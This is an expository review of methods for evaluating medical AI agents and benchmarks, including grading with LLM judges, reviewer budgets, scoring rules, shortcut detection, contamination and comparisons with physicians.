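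These figures assume that the items are independent. Gumus treated questions from the same Cochrane review as a single cluster, because an agent that finds the review for one question has also found the answers to any others from it. Four agents each attempted all 65 questions three times, for a total of 780 runs, and the results still didn't show which agent in any pair was better. Liu and colleagues point out that MedAgentBench's 300 tasks come from only ten templates. An agent that misunderstands one template may fail every task built from it, so the set provides far less information than 300 unrelated tasks would.

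Ignoring such details is common. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that typical evaluation software reports standard errors that are 40–60% too small, so the true ones would be 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

### More items or more reviewers

A team with a fixed number of clinician hours can spend them on more items or on more reviews of each item. If writing an item takes w hours, each review takes t hours and each item has r reviewers, a budget of H hours buys

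n = H / (w + rt)

items. More items reduce the standard error, whereas more reviews reduce the number of wrong reference answers. A wrong answer key causes a different sort of error, because it pushes the score in one direction however many items there are. The two combine as

(total error)² = (shortfall from wrong answers)² + p(1 − p) / n

Suppose the team has 120 hours, which would cost $24,000 at the US rate, and spends half an hour writing each item and a quarter of an hour on each review, as Hisada and colleagues budgeted. It can produce 160 items with one reviewer each or 120 with two. Suppose also that 10% of the draft answers are wrong, that each reviewer independently catches 70% of the errors still present, and that a model never gives the same wrong answer.

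| | One reviewer, 160 items | Two reviewers, 120 items |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reference answers left | 3% | 0.9% |
| Total error for a model that is right 70% of the time | 4.2 points | 4.3 points |
| Total error for a model that is right 97% of the time | 3.5 points | 2.0 points |

For the weaker model, it makes almost no difference how the team divides its hours between adding items and reviewing them, unless it skips review altogether. That would allow 240 items but raise the total error to 7.7 points. For the stronger model, a second reviewer is clearly worthwhile. The model makes so few mistakes that, with one reviewer, errors in the answer key account for half or more of its apparent failures. A second reviewer also helps more when the team has more hours. With 1,200 hours, the weaker model's total error is 2.4 points with one reviewer and 1.5 with two, because the additional items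 have already made the standard error small.

If the aim is to rank models, however, having 3% of the reference answers wrong shrinks a true gap of 10 points only to 9.7, so the team would do better with 160 items unless it suspects that the errors favour one model.

Adding items is also better than adding verdicts per item when clinicians grade replies directly and nobody has to write anything. The square of the standard error is (A + B/r) / n, where n is the number of cases, r is the number of physicians grading each case, A is the variation between cases, and B is the disagreement between physicians about the same case. The HealthBench verdicts, on which physicians disagreed 22.5% of the time, give about 0.065 for A and 0.11 for B. The standard error is then 1.3 points for one verdict on each of 1,000 cases, compared with 1.6 for two verdicts on each of 500. But measuring how often physicians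 disagree requires more than one verdict per case, so a reasonable compromise is to have several clinicians judge a subset independently, as in Ashraf and colleagues' approach.

### Where clinicians' time can be saved

Machine drafts work well for routine changes. In JHealthBench-L, specialists accepted the language model's version of 80.7% of the criteria and rewrote only 4.4% from scratch. The specialists were more useful for changing point weights, splitting criteria that tested two things at once, and removing duplicates. Hisada and colleagues had told the model not to change points or to add, delete, merge or split criteria, so a model with more freedom might have done some of this work too, though they see the division of labour as natural.

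The drafts also introduced mistakes that were hard to spot. Independent reviewers found five criteria that looked Japanese but still contained foreign assumptions. One type of mistake was replacing a service that doesn't exist in Japan with the name of a Japanese institution. No group of physicians worked without drafts, so it isn't clear how much time the drafts saved.

Shah and colleagues also had OpenAI's o3 write complete rubrics. These cost about two cents each, compared with $29.50 for a clinician's rubric at an assumed $100 an hour. The team used each rubric to rank ten notes per case and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. For the first four versions of the company's program, rankings from two clinicians' rubrics agreed more with each other (0.47–0.57) than with rankings from o3's rubrics (0.34–0.44). For the last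 three versions, agreement between clinicians fell to 0.38–0.43, while their agreement with o3 was 0.42–0.46.

Shah and colleagues attribute this partly to the high scores of the later notes, which differed little from one another, and partly to improvement in the machine's rubrics. The second explanation is doubtful because the model wrote one rubric per case, apparently for use with all seven versions, so the rubrics would not have changed between versions. The rubrics also cover only how faithfully a note records the consultation. Cheap rubrics may be good enough to detect whether a new version of such a program has become worse, but this study does not show that they would catch a dangerous treatment plan.

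Another way to save time is to have clinicians review only suspicious items. At 20 minutes an item, reading the 279 that a model flagged in MedCalc-Bench would take 93 hours, compared with 349 hours for the whole test. But any error the screening misses stays in the test, and a sensible-looking rule can miss many. JHealthBench-L's independent reviewers read every criterion and flagged 65, including about 21 of the 149 for which the specialist had kept the plain machine translation. If they had read only the criteria with new wording, they would have missed about a third of the problems.

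Less specialised reviewers are easier to find and often cheaper. *PhysicianBench* relied mostly on internists, and *LLMEval-Med* used supervised medical students alongside physicians, but neither measured what a specialist would have added. *ClinConsensus* came closest by having a group of 90 physicians, 80 of them still in training, and a group of 45 senior physicians apply the same rubrics to the same 2,750 replies. The junior group marked 51.0% of the criteria as met and the senior group 54.3%. Their agreement averaged 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

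That result is encouraging for using junior doctors as graders, although it's unclear how much of the disagreement was due to seniority without figures for agreement within each group. It also doesn't show that junior doctors could write the rubrics or spot errors in them. Physicians hired in another country at $125 an hour instead of $200 may be just as competent but follow different guidelines. In Google's comparison of US and international advice, this alone could change scores by 11 points.

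Reusing a test set saves the most time. Canvas Medical applied its 823 cases to seven versions of its program, which spread the 919 hours to about 131 per version. The median score rose from 84% to about 95%, and in the last three versions at least a quarter of the scores were perfect. By then the test could still detect a much worse version, but few improvements. The developers had also seen the results after each round, so some of the gain may have come from fitting the program to these cases.

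Reusing somebody else's test carries over its faults, as happened with the HealthBench rubrics in Japan. A public test may also end up in the training data of later models. *ClinConsensus* tries to delay this by publishing only its 900 easiest cases, without the reference answers, and sharing the other 1,600 with researchers who agree to restrictions on their use. But this means fewer outsiders will check the difficult cases, which are the most likely to contain errors.

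## How answers are graded once the clinicians have left

Clinicians check a test set once, before any agent takes it. Software then grades every run, because there are too many verdicts for people to give. *ClinConsensus* scored 11 models on 2,500 cases with 30 criteria each, which takes 825,000 verdicts. At one minute per verdict, a physician would need almost 14,000 hours. Published scores therefore depend on the grader as well as on the reference answers and rubrics, and a fault in the grader affects every model that takes the test.

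### Code, language models and a mixture

Liu and colleagues chose a grader for each PhysicianBench checkpoint based on what the checkpoint tests. If the agent was supposed to change the patient's record, a program searches the record for the change. To check a prescription, it looks for an order with the right drug, a dose in the accepted range and the right frequency. It ignores orders that predate the task, so an agent gets no credit for a drug the patient was already taking.

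The program gives the same verdict every time, but it checks only for what its author specified. In the adrenal case, Liu and colleagues count the missing cardiology referral as a failure to act. Yet the part of the plan they print recommends a referral only if blood pressure is still poorly controlled after four to six weeks. A doctor might reasonably wait before ordering it, and a search of the record can't show whether a missing order was postponed or forgotten. The program could also pass an agent that placed a harmful order along with the right one, unless another checkpoint covers the harm.

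Some checkpoints have one correct value that agents may express in different ways. One example is the CHA₂DS₂-VASc score, which estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. A program calculates the score from the patient's age, sex and recorded diagnoses. A language model then finds the score in the agent's note, and the program compares the two. The language model only has to read a number, so its medical judgement hardly matters.

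PhysicianBench grades reasoning and written notes with an *LLM judge*, a language model that evaluates another model's output. The judge's rubric lists the required content with the correct values, a series of checks, and the conditions for "pass", "partial" and "fail". A rubric for a management plan may require correct laboratory values, a suitable guideline, reasons that fit the patient, and no unsafe advice.

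The adrenal run shows why code isn't enough to grade answers. The agent retrieved a clinic note that gave the correct form of the disease and its cause, then wrote the wrong form in its plan. A program that checked only which notes the agent had opened would have missed the error. A judge with a good rubric should catch the contradiction, but Liu and colleagues don't report how often their judge agrees with clinicians.

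### How closely LLM judges match clinicians

HealthBench uses GPT-4.1, a general OpenAI model, to grade answers. Raw agreement with the physicians would have been a poor test of this grader, because marking every criterion "met" would match their judgments 77% of the time, almost as often as two physicians agree with each other.

OpenAI used *macro F1* instead. The F1 score for "met" is twice the number of cases that both the judge and the physician marked "met", divided by the total number of "met" verdicts the two gave. The F1 for "not met" is calculated the same way, and macro F1 is the average of the two. The judge that marks everything "met" gets 0.87 for "met" and zero for "not met", so its macro F1 is 0.44.

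As the judge, GPT-4.1 scored a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians' grades. Agreement rates among HealthBench's physicians imply a macro F1 of about 0.68 for one physician against another (0.85 for "met" and 0.51 for "not met"), so GPT-4.1 matched the physicians about as well as they matched each other.

*ClinConsensus* reports a similar result for its main judge, GPT-5.1. The judge's macro F1 was 0.78 against a mostly junior group of physicians and 0.74 against a senior group, while the two groups averaged 0.77 against each other. But GPT-5.1 marked only 36.9% of the criteria as met, while the physicians marked 51–54%. A judge can therefore agree with physicians about as well as they agree with each other and still lower every model's score by about 15 points.

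The team's other judge, a small model trained on physicians' verdicts, did better, with 0.84 and 0.81. The team tested it on answers from models not included in its training data, but apparently to the same 250 cases, so the judge may do less well on new cases. The team kept the stricter GPT-5.1 for its main scores, partly to avoid relying on a judge trained on its own physicians' labels. On the full test, the two judges' rankings shared four of the top five models but only two of the top three.

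*Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 37 medical test sets, 13 of which require free-text answers. A jury of three language models grades these answers, with each model rating accuracy, completeness and clarity. Twenty clinicians rated 56 of the answers in the same way, 31 of them notes of patient visits and 25 replies to patients' questions. The intraclass correlation was 0.47 between the jury and the clinicians, compared with 0.43 among the clinicians.

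With only 56 answers, a difference of 0.04 is too small to show that the jury is better than a clinician. The answers also come from only two of the 13 free-text test sets, a limitation that Bedi and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers tried seven combinations of jurors, and all seven agreed on the best and worst models in 12 of the 13 sets. That shows the jurors are consistent, though they could all be wrong in the same way.

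The evidence for MedCTA is weaker. A clinician scored 144 runs, and Ashraf and colleagues report a correlation of 0.62 between the clinician's scores and their LLM judge's. They had no automatic scores for the individual runs, so they calculated the correlation from only four pairs of averages, one pair for each model. The clinician ranked GPT-5.4 above Claude Opus 4.6, and Gemini 3 Flash above Qwen3.5-9B, but the judge's averages put both pairs in the opposite order.

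The rank correlation, which considers only the order of the models, was 0.60. Five of the 24 possible orders of four models would agree with the clinician's order at least that well, so a random order would do so about one time in five. The judge also gave lower scores, averaging 15 out of 100 compared with the clinician's 28.5, although its averages cover all 107 tasks. Ashraf and colleagues use the automatic scores to diagnose weaknesses and say these scores do not replace expert review.

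### Agreement and accuracy

Bedi and colleagues also tried BERTScore, an older program that measures how closely an answer's text resembles the reference answer. Its correlation with the clinicians was 0.44, also slightly higher than the clinicians' correlation with each other. They point out that such measures can't assess whether an answer is medically accurate or safe, so a correlation this high isn't enough to show that a grader is right.

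When clinicians often disagree with each other, their rate of agreement is a low standard for a judge to meet. A careless panel would agree even less often, which would make the same judge look better by comparison.

A judge can agree with physicians as often as they agree with each other and still be much less accurate than they are, or slightly more accurate. Suppose each physician gives the right verdict on 87% of criteria and they make their mistakes independently. Two physicians will then agree about 77% of the time, which is close to the HealthBench figure. Now suppose a judge also agrees with a physician 77% of the time. If its mistakes are independent of the physician's, it too is right 87% of the time. If it is wrong on every criterion where the physician is wrong, plus others, it is right only 64% of the time. If it corrects all of the physician's mistakes and adds some of its own,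 it is right 90% of the time.

When many physicians grade, their individual errors partly cancel out, but a single judge repeats its mistakes. If a judge accepts every plan that includes a real disease and a matching drug, it will pass the wrong adrenal plan every time. Such cases may be too rare to change the judge's macro F1 noticeably, even though they matter more than many disagreements about tone.

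Bedi and colleagues also looked for faulty reference answers in five of their test sets and found that in two of them, more than 5% might be faulty. In these two sets, the jury gave similar average marks whether or not the reference answer looked faulty. They take this as a sign that the method is robust, but it could also mean that the jury makes little use of the reference answer and relies on its own medical knowledge. The clinicians' work on the reference answers would then have little effect on the scores.

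Planting known mistakes in good answers would be a better test of a judge, just as it would be for clinicians who review drafts. It would also show which kinds of mistake the judge misses, which an average can't do.

### The reward for longer answers

A rubric that gives a point for each item favours long answers, because an extra sentence may earn a point and rarely loses one. ClinConsensus has no deductions, so extra sentences carry no penalty. HealthBench deducts points for undesirable content, so a long reply has more chances to lose points. Even so, Bedi and colleagues argue that HealthBench's rubrics reward exhaustive, cautious replies, which suit a chatbot advising patients on its own better than an assistant for a busy doctor.

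General advice is the easiest material for a model to add to an answer. On average, the models tested in *ClinConsensus* met 60.2% of the criteria that recur across many cases, such as including a disclaimer, but only 38.8% of those specific to the patient's condition.

Length may also explain why physicians scored lower than the models in the same project. Physicians from leading Chinese hospitals wrote answers to 285 of the cases, and other physicians graded them. The answers met 34% of the criteria, while the models met between 39.6% and 52.1% across the full test, even with the stricter GPT-5.1 as judge. The physicians presumably knew more than they wrote down. A doctor who writes "check kidney function and adjust the dose" may consider the answer complete, while a model goes on to list the warning signs, follow-up visits and local insurance rules.

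Developers can adjust for length by estimating how much scores rise with each extra hundred words, then comparing the models at the same length. Suppose scores rise by 2 points per hundred words. Model A scores 60 with replies of 600 words, and model B scores 57 with replies of 350 words. At 350 words, model A's expected score would be 55, which is 2 points below model B's.

Adjusting scores for length is also imperfect, because some questions need long answers. If difficult cases produce both longer replies and lower scores, an estimate across all cases will understate the reward for length. Comparing replies of different lengths to the same question gives a safer estimate. Even then, the adjustment treats necessary warnings and padding alike. Publishing the adjusted and unadjusted scores, along with the average reply length, lets readers see how much the ranking depends on the adjustment.

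### Averages, thresholds and all-or-nothing

A scoring rule has to turn verdicts on separate criteria into one number. HealthBench adds up the points and divides by the maximum possible, so an answer can earn partial credit, and a good explanation can make up for a missing safety check.

ClinConsensus tries to limit this with a threshold. An answer that meets fewer than 10 of the 30 criteria scores zero, and from there the score rises in equal steps to 100% for all 30. The team chose 10 because the physicians' own answers met 10.19 criteria on average. An all-or-nothing rule gives credit only for meeting every criterion. The three rules treat the same answers very differently:

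| Criteria met, out of 30 | Average | ClinConsensus threshold | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 33% | 5% | 0% |
| 16 | 53% | 33% | 0% |
| 29 | 97% | 95% | 0% |
| 30 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The best model in *ClinConsensus*, GPT-5.2, scored 52.1% by averaging and 32.9% under the threshold rule. The team found gaps of this size for all 11 models and treats them as evidence that many answers collect scattered points without covering enough of the case. But the formula produces most of the gap. As the table shows, an answer that meets 16 criteria is well above the threshold but still loses 20 points under the rule. Answers below the threshold narrow the gap, because the rule gives them zero instead of a negative score.

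The near misses give the team better evidence. In 2,608 of the 27,500 answers, or about 9%, the model met eight or nine criteria and got no credit. About 80% of what these answers left out was specific to the case. No model reached the threshold in 160 of the 2,500 cases. In one of them, a patient on immunotherapy for cancer had suspected lung inflammation from the treatment, and every model left out the same specialist tests and the steps for managing the drug's side effects.

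The threshold is low for a measure of adequate care. It is based on what physicians happened to write, and their median answer met nine criteria, so at least half of the answers used to set the threshold would score zero under it. The score also weights every criterion equally, so an answer can reach 10 without mentioning a drug interaction that could kill the patient. The team says that the score is not a test of fitness for clinical use, and it leaves weighted criteria and penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

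### Reading the PhysicianBench results

PhysicianBench uses the all-or-nothing rule, which suits tasks where every step matters. An agent that chooses the right drug but never places the order has not treated the patient. The rule also produces low scores from fairly high rates of success on individual steps. With an average of 6.7 checkpoints per task and a 90% chance of passing each one, an agent would complete

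0.9^6.7 ≈ 0.49

or about 49% of tasks, provided that failures at different checkpoints are independent. The table turns this calculation around for five of the 12 models that Liu and colleagues tested.

| Model | Tasks completed in one attempt (pass@1) | Tasks completed in all three attempts (pass^3) | Checkpoint success implied by pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 28% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 18% | 84% |
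| GPT-5.4 | 27.7% | 13% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 18.7% | 6% | 78% |
| Grok-4.20 | 5.3% | 1% | 65% |

On this estimate, GPT-5.5 completed almost nine times as many tasks as Grok-4.20, although its success rate on single checkpoints was less than one and a half times as high. The number of completed tasks is the more relevant measure for a hospital that wants an agent to finish jobs alone, but a doctor who will check and complete the agent's work may care more about the checkpoints.

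The last column is probably too high, because the failures are not independent. Liu and colleagues found that most faults in the written notes followed from earlier mistakes, as when the wrong adrenal diagnosis carried over into the plan. When failures cluster like this, an agent can fail more checkpoints and still complete the same number of tasks. In the extreme case, an agent that passed 90% of the 670 checkpoints could complete 90 tasks, if all its failures fell in the other ten. It would complete only 33 if each failure fell in a different task.

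GPT-5.5 succeeded on 46.3% of attempts but completed only 28% of tasks on all three attempts. If every task had the same 46.3% chance of success each time, the agent would have completed only about 10% of them three times in a row. The actual figure is much higher because the agent handled some tasks reliably. Those tasks account for about 60% of its successes, and the other 40% came from tasks it failed at least once.

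The all-or-nothing score also doesn't show how serious a failure was. For the two models that Liu and colleagues examined closely, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, most failures of clinical reasoning were incomplete answers or near misses. The agent had understood the case but left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a warning. Outright wrong conclusions were rare. The adrenal run, which ended in a wrong diagnosis, is not typical, but it counts the same as a run that omitted one follow-up test.

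GPT-5.5 seems to have led because it was more thorough. It averaged 42 tool calls per task, compared with 25 for Claude Opus 4.6, and included more of the items the rubrics required. It had fewer failures of every kind, but the two models reached wrong conclusions at a similar rate, so Liu and colleagues see no gap in medical knowledge. More calls don't guarantee success, since Kimi-K2.6 also averaged 42 and completed 17% of the tasks.

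GPT-5.5 did worse on treatment planning, completing 40.7% of those tasks compared with 54.9% of the tasks that involved investigating a condition or assessing its risk. These results date from May 2026 and developers have since released stronger models, so the figures are more useful for understanding the scoring than for judging what agents can do now.

### Right answers from faulty investigations

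An agent can also reach the right answer by a method that would fail with another patient. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is designed to detect this. Its 750 cases are based on real hospital records and cover 25 kinds of question that come up when staff review past care, such as whether a patient's kidneys were injured within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent searches the record, consults a set of clinical guidelines and answers "yes", "no", "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous".

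In a summary for Scale AI, the company behind the test, Chatrath, Zhu and Xue (2026) describe a patient with liver disease who became confused. Such confusion has several known triggers, and the agent had to decide whether the record established one. The correct verdict was "lack of data". The obvious explanation was that the patient had stopped taking a medicine that prevents such episodes, but the patient also had fluid in the abdomen that nobody had tested for infection, the most dangerous possible trigger. Thirteen of the 16 systems gave a definite answer anyway. Seven ruled out infection because the blood cultures, urine cultures and chest X-ray were clear, although none of these tests examines the fluid.

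The same shortcut would lead to the right verdict in a patient whose fluid happened to be uninfected. The test's clinicians therefore listed forbidden shortcuts for each kind of question. *Defect-free accuracy* counts a verdict only if it is correct and the agent took none of these shortcuts.

The systems' ordinary accuracy ranged from 65.3% to 76.1%. Their defect-free accuracy was 4.8 to 14.8 points lower, which changed the ranking. Gemini 3.1 Pro was close to the leaders in ordinary accuracy, at 72.7%, but its defect-free accuracy was 57.9%, below all but one of the systems built on Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. About one in five of Gemini's correct verdicts had involved a forbidden shortcut.

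Repeating the test would not have exposed most of the wrong verdicts. When Chatrath and colleagues ran each case three times, the share of cases a system got right every time was only 8.3 to 12.6 percentage points below its average accuracy, mainly because it tended to repeat the same wrong answer. The systems also gave a definite verdict in 21.3–55.3% of cases where the record didn't support one, but withheld a verdict in only 7.3–16.5% of cases where it did.

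The ranking has its own weakness because language models supplied most of the reference verdicts. Three systems, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, judged every case using the clinicians' full instructions. They all agreed on 556 cases and split two to one on 183, for which the majority verdict was used. Only the 11 cases with three different verdicts went to clinicians. The Google system used Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was also one of the models being tested. It therefore helped set the answers it was graded against, and any errors it shares with the other two systems would count in its favour.

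Clinicians judged a sample of the cases without seeing the models' verdicts. The reference verdict matched theirs in 91% of the cases for which they had a defined answer (kappa 0.87), which is good agreement for this field. But errors in even a few per cent of reference verdicts could change the ranking of systems with close scores. Such errors are less likely to explain Gemini's fall of 14.8 points, because they affect both kinds of accuracy.

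### When another route is just as good

MedCTA compares the agent's steps with a reference trajectory, whereas forbidding particular shortcuts leaves the agent free to choose its own route. In one of MedCTA's scoring modes, the agent is given the first steps of the trajectory and has to choose the next tool. It scores one if it picks the reference tool or a tool the task lists as equivalent, and zero otherwise. If it answers before the reference trajectory ends, it gets no credit for the remaining steps.

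These rules can penalise a good agent. In the example about gut tissue, the panel labels alone give the answer, but the reference trajectory also includes steps for describing the whole image and then one region of it. An agent that read only the labels and then answered would get full marks for the answer but lose the marks for the other two steps. An agent that described the image before reading the labels would have its first tool choice marked wrong, although the order makes no difference. A list of equivalent tools helps when two tools do the same job, but not when a step is unnecessary or could come later.

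The results suggest that following the reference sequence of tools closely has little to do with answering correctly. Across about 2,000 runs, Ashraf and colleagues found five that used exactly the reference sequence, and none reached the correct answer. Of the 36 runs that matched at least the first two steps, one was correct (2.8%), compared with 10.7% of all runs. These groups are far too small to show that following the reference lowers accuracy, but they don't support using similarity to the reference as a measure of quality.

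Most low scores in MedCTA reflect real failures. The best agent answered only 31.5% of the questions correctly, and that score doesn't depend on how it reached its answers. In 64.2% of runs, the agent formatted or handled a tool call incorrectly. In 99.2% of runs, it used fewer tools than the reference, which Ashraf and colleagues interpret as stopping too early. Because so few answers were correct, that interpretation is usually fair, but it would be wrong for an agent that had found a shorter route.

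Ashraf and colleagues also told three models which tool to use at each step. Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 31.3% to 66.4%, and GPT-5.4 from 31.5% to 49.5%, so the reference trajectories contain useful guidance. But GPT-5.4 scored 60.7% when it looked at the image and answered without any tools, so a route that clinicians have approved as reasonable isn't necessarily the best one for a particular model. The tools may have lowered its score because they return short text descriptions, which leave out details that the model can see in the image.

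PhysicianBench lets agents search the record in any sequence, and its code graders check the medical orders that result. The grading is less flexible about the orders themselves. If a checkpoint requires one drug and the agent prescribes an equally good alternative, the grader finds no match and the whole task fails. The reviewing clinicians could widen the range of accepted answers, but only to include alternatives they thought of in advance.

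Chatrath and colleagues combine their forbidden shortcuts with a list of the evidence each verdict needs. In the kidney example, an agent must establish the patient's normal creatinine level, find every later value within 48 hours of the scan, and check whether the patient was already on dialysis. It can do this in any order and with any of the tools. Clinicians have to think through 25 kinds of question in detail instead of 750 separate cases.

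## Comparing specialised agents with general models and with doctors

Developers of medical agents usually report that their agent beats a general model, a rival's product or a group of doctors. The comparison can be unfair even if every score is correct. One side may have trained on similar questions or used a better search engine, and the scoring may favour the way one side tends to answer.

### A small agent and much larger models

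QuarkMedSearch has 30 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training. Lin and colleagues built it from Tongyi DeepResearch, a general agent of the same size, and compared it with that agent and other general models on their 140-question test.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch (the starting point) | 30 | 40.71% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35 | 43.57% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 | 44.28% |
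| Qwen3.5-Plus | 397 | 51.42% |
| QuarkMedSearch | 30 | 55.71% |
| Seed1.8 | not given | 55.71% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1,000 | 56.74% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 671 | 57.14% |
| GLM-5 | 744 | 58.57% |

The scores of the agent and GLM-5 differ by four questions, which is too few to rank the two. The scores do support the claim that further training lifted a small model by 15 points, to about the level of general models more than ten times its size.

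Every model in this test had the same instructions, tools and limits, which is fairer than using the scores each developer reported. But Lin and colleagues had built this set-up for their own agent, which had been trained in a similar environment, while the other models were new to it.

An agent's set-up can change its score by almost as much as the training did. A long search can reach the limit of how much text a model can take in. When Lin and colleagues let their agent clear its history at that point and start again, its score on BrowseComp, a collection of web-search puzzles, rose from 47.0% to 57.6%. GLM-5's published score on the same puzzles rises from 62.0% to 75.9% with similar techniques.

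### Practice on the same kind of question

No key entity in the test was also a core entity in the training data, so the agent can't score points by recalling what it learned about a particular rare disease. But the software that produced the training questions also produced some of the test questions, and it replaces names with descriptions, which gives the questions a recognisable style.

An agent that has practised on many such questions may learn how to break them into steps. Given "an inherited disease in which a metal builds up in the liver", it will look for the name of the disease, probably an uncommon one, and use that name to find the next clue. This skill helps even with diseases the agent has never encountered, but it helps much less with a question from a doctor, who would normally name the disease.

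The agent's results on other teams' tests give some idea of how much of the gain is real. It improved by 12.2 points on BrowseComp-ZH, a set of general questions in Chinese, by 7.0 on Xbench DeepSearch and by 4.4 on the English BrowseComp. Much of the 15-point medical gain could therefore be a general improvement in searching, especially on the Chinese web. The gains on these tests could also partly reflect familiarity with the style of question, because Lin and colleagues designed their software to produce questions as hard as BrowseComp's and hid the clues in a similar way.

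The timing of the gains also fits either explanation, that the agent learned about medicine or that it learned about the software's questions. The first stage of training, on short searches, added 9.3 points on the medical test but only 4.0 on BrowseComp-ZH and 0.6 on BrowseComp.

Lin and colleagues report only a combined score for the borrowed and generated questions. Reporting the two scores separately would be a simple control. The agent answered 21 more of the 140 questions correctly than Tongyi DeepResearch. If half of the questions were generated and 18 of the 21 were among them, familiarity would be the likely explanation for the lead. An even split would point to better searching.

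A stronger control would use new questions from clinicians who had never seen the software's output. The developers could also train a second copy of Tongyi DeepResearch on as many general questions as they used medical ones for the first. If both copies did equally well on the clinicians' questions, the medical training would have helped no more than the general training.

Two of the software's filters could also have affected the comparison. The first removed questions that the best available Qwen model could answer from memory. Tongyi DeepResearch was developed from a Qwen model, so this filter probably made the test harder for Lin and colleagues' agent and the three Qwen models than for GLM-5 or Kimi. The second kept only questions that several agents had all answered correctly. Lin and colleagues don't name those agents, but any that also took the test had an advantage.

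Lin and colleagues also tested the search training on a more realistic task, writing long reports on medical topics. Medical experts compared reports from two versions of a model, one with this training and one without. They preferred the reports from the version with the training in 48.9% of comparisons and those from the other version in 27.7%, and called the rest ties. This is encouraging because writing reports is very different from solving the puzzles. But the percentages are consistent with as few as 47 comparisons, in which case chance alone would produce a split this uneven about one time in eight.

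### Better training or better tools

Using another team's test avoids the shared software, but the test may still have too few questions to separate two systems. *MedResearcher-R1* (2025) describes a medical search agent that answered 27.5 of 50 questions correctly on MedBrowseComp, a test from outside the project, compared with 25.5 for a deep-research system based on OpenAI's o3. With 50 questions, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 questions, so a two-question lead could easily be due to chance.

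Even a larger lead would have been hard to interpret. The agent had a special tool for searching drug-approval data, prescription databases, trial registries and medical papers, and the test is about finding facts in such sources. Its developers had also trained it on examples of o3 using their tools. The natural control is to rerun the test with o3 using the same tools. If o3 then matched the agent, the tools would explain the lead, and a hospital could buy access to the databases instead of a specialised model.

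Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepMed*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model to search the web for medical evidence. Its score on MedQA, the set of licensing questions, rose from 82.2% to 88.2%. However, some of its training questions came from the training sections of older medical tests, including MedQA. This is a normal use of those sections, but it gives the model practice with the exam's style that a general agent may not have had.

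Tongyi DeepResearch scored 87.9% on the same questions. Across all seven medical tests, the specialised model averaged 69.5% and Tongyi DeepResearch 67.1%. Each model led on one of the two hardest tests, by about a point. The specialised model did well for its size, but its advantage over a general search agent was far smaller than the 15-point advantage on QuarkMedSearch's own test. The two projects trained different models, so this contrast is only suggestive.

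### Questions a model may have seen

A comparison is also unfair if one model's training data included the test questions. Researchers call this *contamination*, and the term also covers answers that an agent can look up during the test. Contamination is hard to rule out because many developers don't disclose their training data. QuarkMedSearch's borrowed questions are at risk, since BrowseComp and Humanity's Last Exam are both public.

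One solution is to keep replacing the test. In *LiveClin*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) plan to do this every January and July, using patient cases that medical journals published in the previous six months. The first edition has 1,407 cases and 6,605 multiple-choice questions with ten options each. The questions follow a patient from the first examination to long-term treatment, and a model gets credit for a case only if it answers all of them correctly. The best model of 2025 did so in 35.7% of cases.

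The team also tested models on cases from different periods. GPT-5 solved as many as 45.0% of cases published before its training data ended, and nearly 10 percentage points fewer of those published afterwards. The researchers attribute the drop to both contamination and outdated knowledge. If GPT-5 had memorised the older cases, its score on them was too high, but if its knowledge was outdated, that score may have been fair when the cases were new. Giving the model the latest guidelines would help to separate the two explanations, because guidelines should correct outdated knowledge but not make up for the lack of memorised answers. The newer cases may also have been harder.

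A private monthly version of the test is meant to show whether developers are tuning their models to the public one. The team is reassured that scores and rankings stayed stable. But all nine models' scores rose by 1.3 or 1.4 points in July 2025, then fell by 2.5 to 2.8 in August. Such even changes are surprising for models whose scores range from 8% to 37%, since easier cases would normally help some models more than others.

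Renewal offers less protection against search agents. The cases come from open-access articles, so an agent could find the original report and read the diagnosis. The test would have to block access to those articles, much as Gumus hid the Cochrane reviews. Renewal is also expensive. Wang and colleagues estimate that each new edition of *LiveClin* costs $53,500, including $45,000 for the stage in which physicians check the questions.

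The test has a similar shared-software problem, because OpenAI's o3 wrote and criticised the questions and was also one of the two best models on them. More than 200 physicians checked the questions and rejected faulty ones, but a medically sound question can still favour the model that wrote it.

The same project compared models with doctors on 100 of the cases. Chief physicians scored highest, and GPT-5 and o3 scored slightly higher than the less senior attending physicians. At these levels of accuracy, a score on 100 cases has a standard error of nearly 5 points, so the models' small lead is not good evidence that they were better than the attending physicians. Much stronger models have been released since then.

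### Doctors on HealthBench Professional

OpenAI's comparison attracted more attention because the gap was larger. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 on HealthBench Professional when it ran inside ChatGPT for Clinicians and 48.1 on its own. Physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7.

The model was the same in both runs, so the 10.9 extra points came from the product around it, which includes a search function for medical literature. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, apparently without such a product. ChatGPT for Clinicians leads it by 12 points, but the two models on their own are only about one point apart.

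Some features of the test probably make the physicians look better against the models than they would on everyday questions. The test includes extra examples that were hard for OpenAI's models, but nobody selected examples that were hard for physicians, so the selection lowers the models' scores more than the physicians'. It should also help Anthropic's and Google's models in the ranking. The examples written to make the model fail also favour the physicians, because they exploit weaknesses of language models that doctors are less likely to share.

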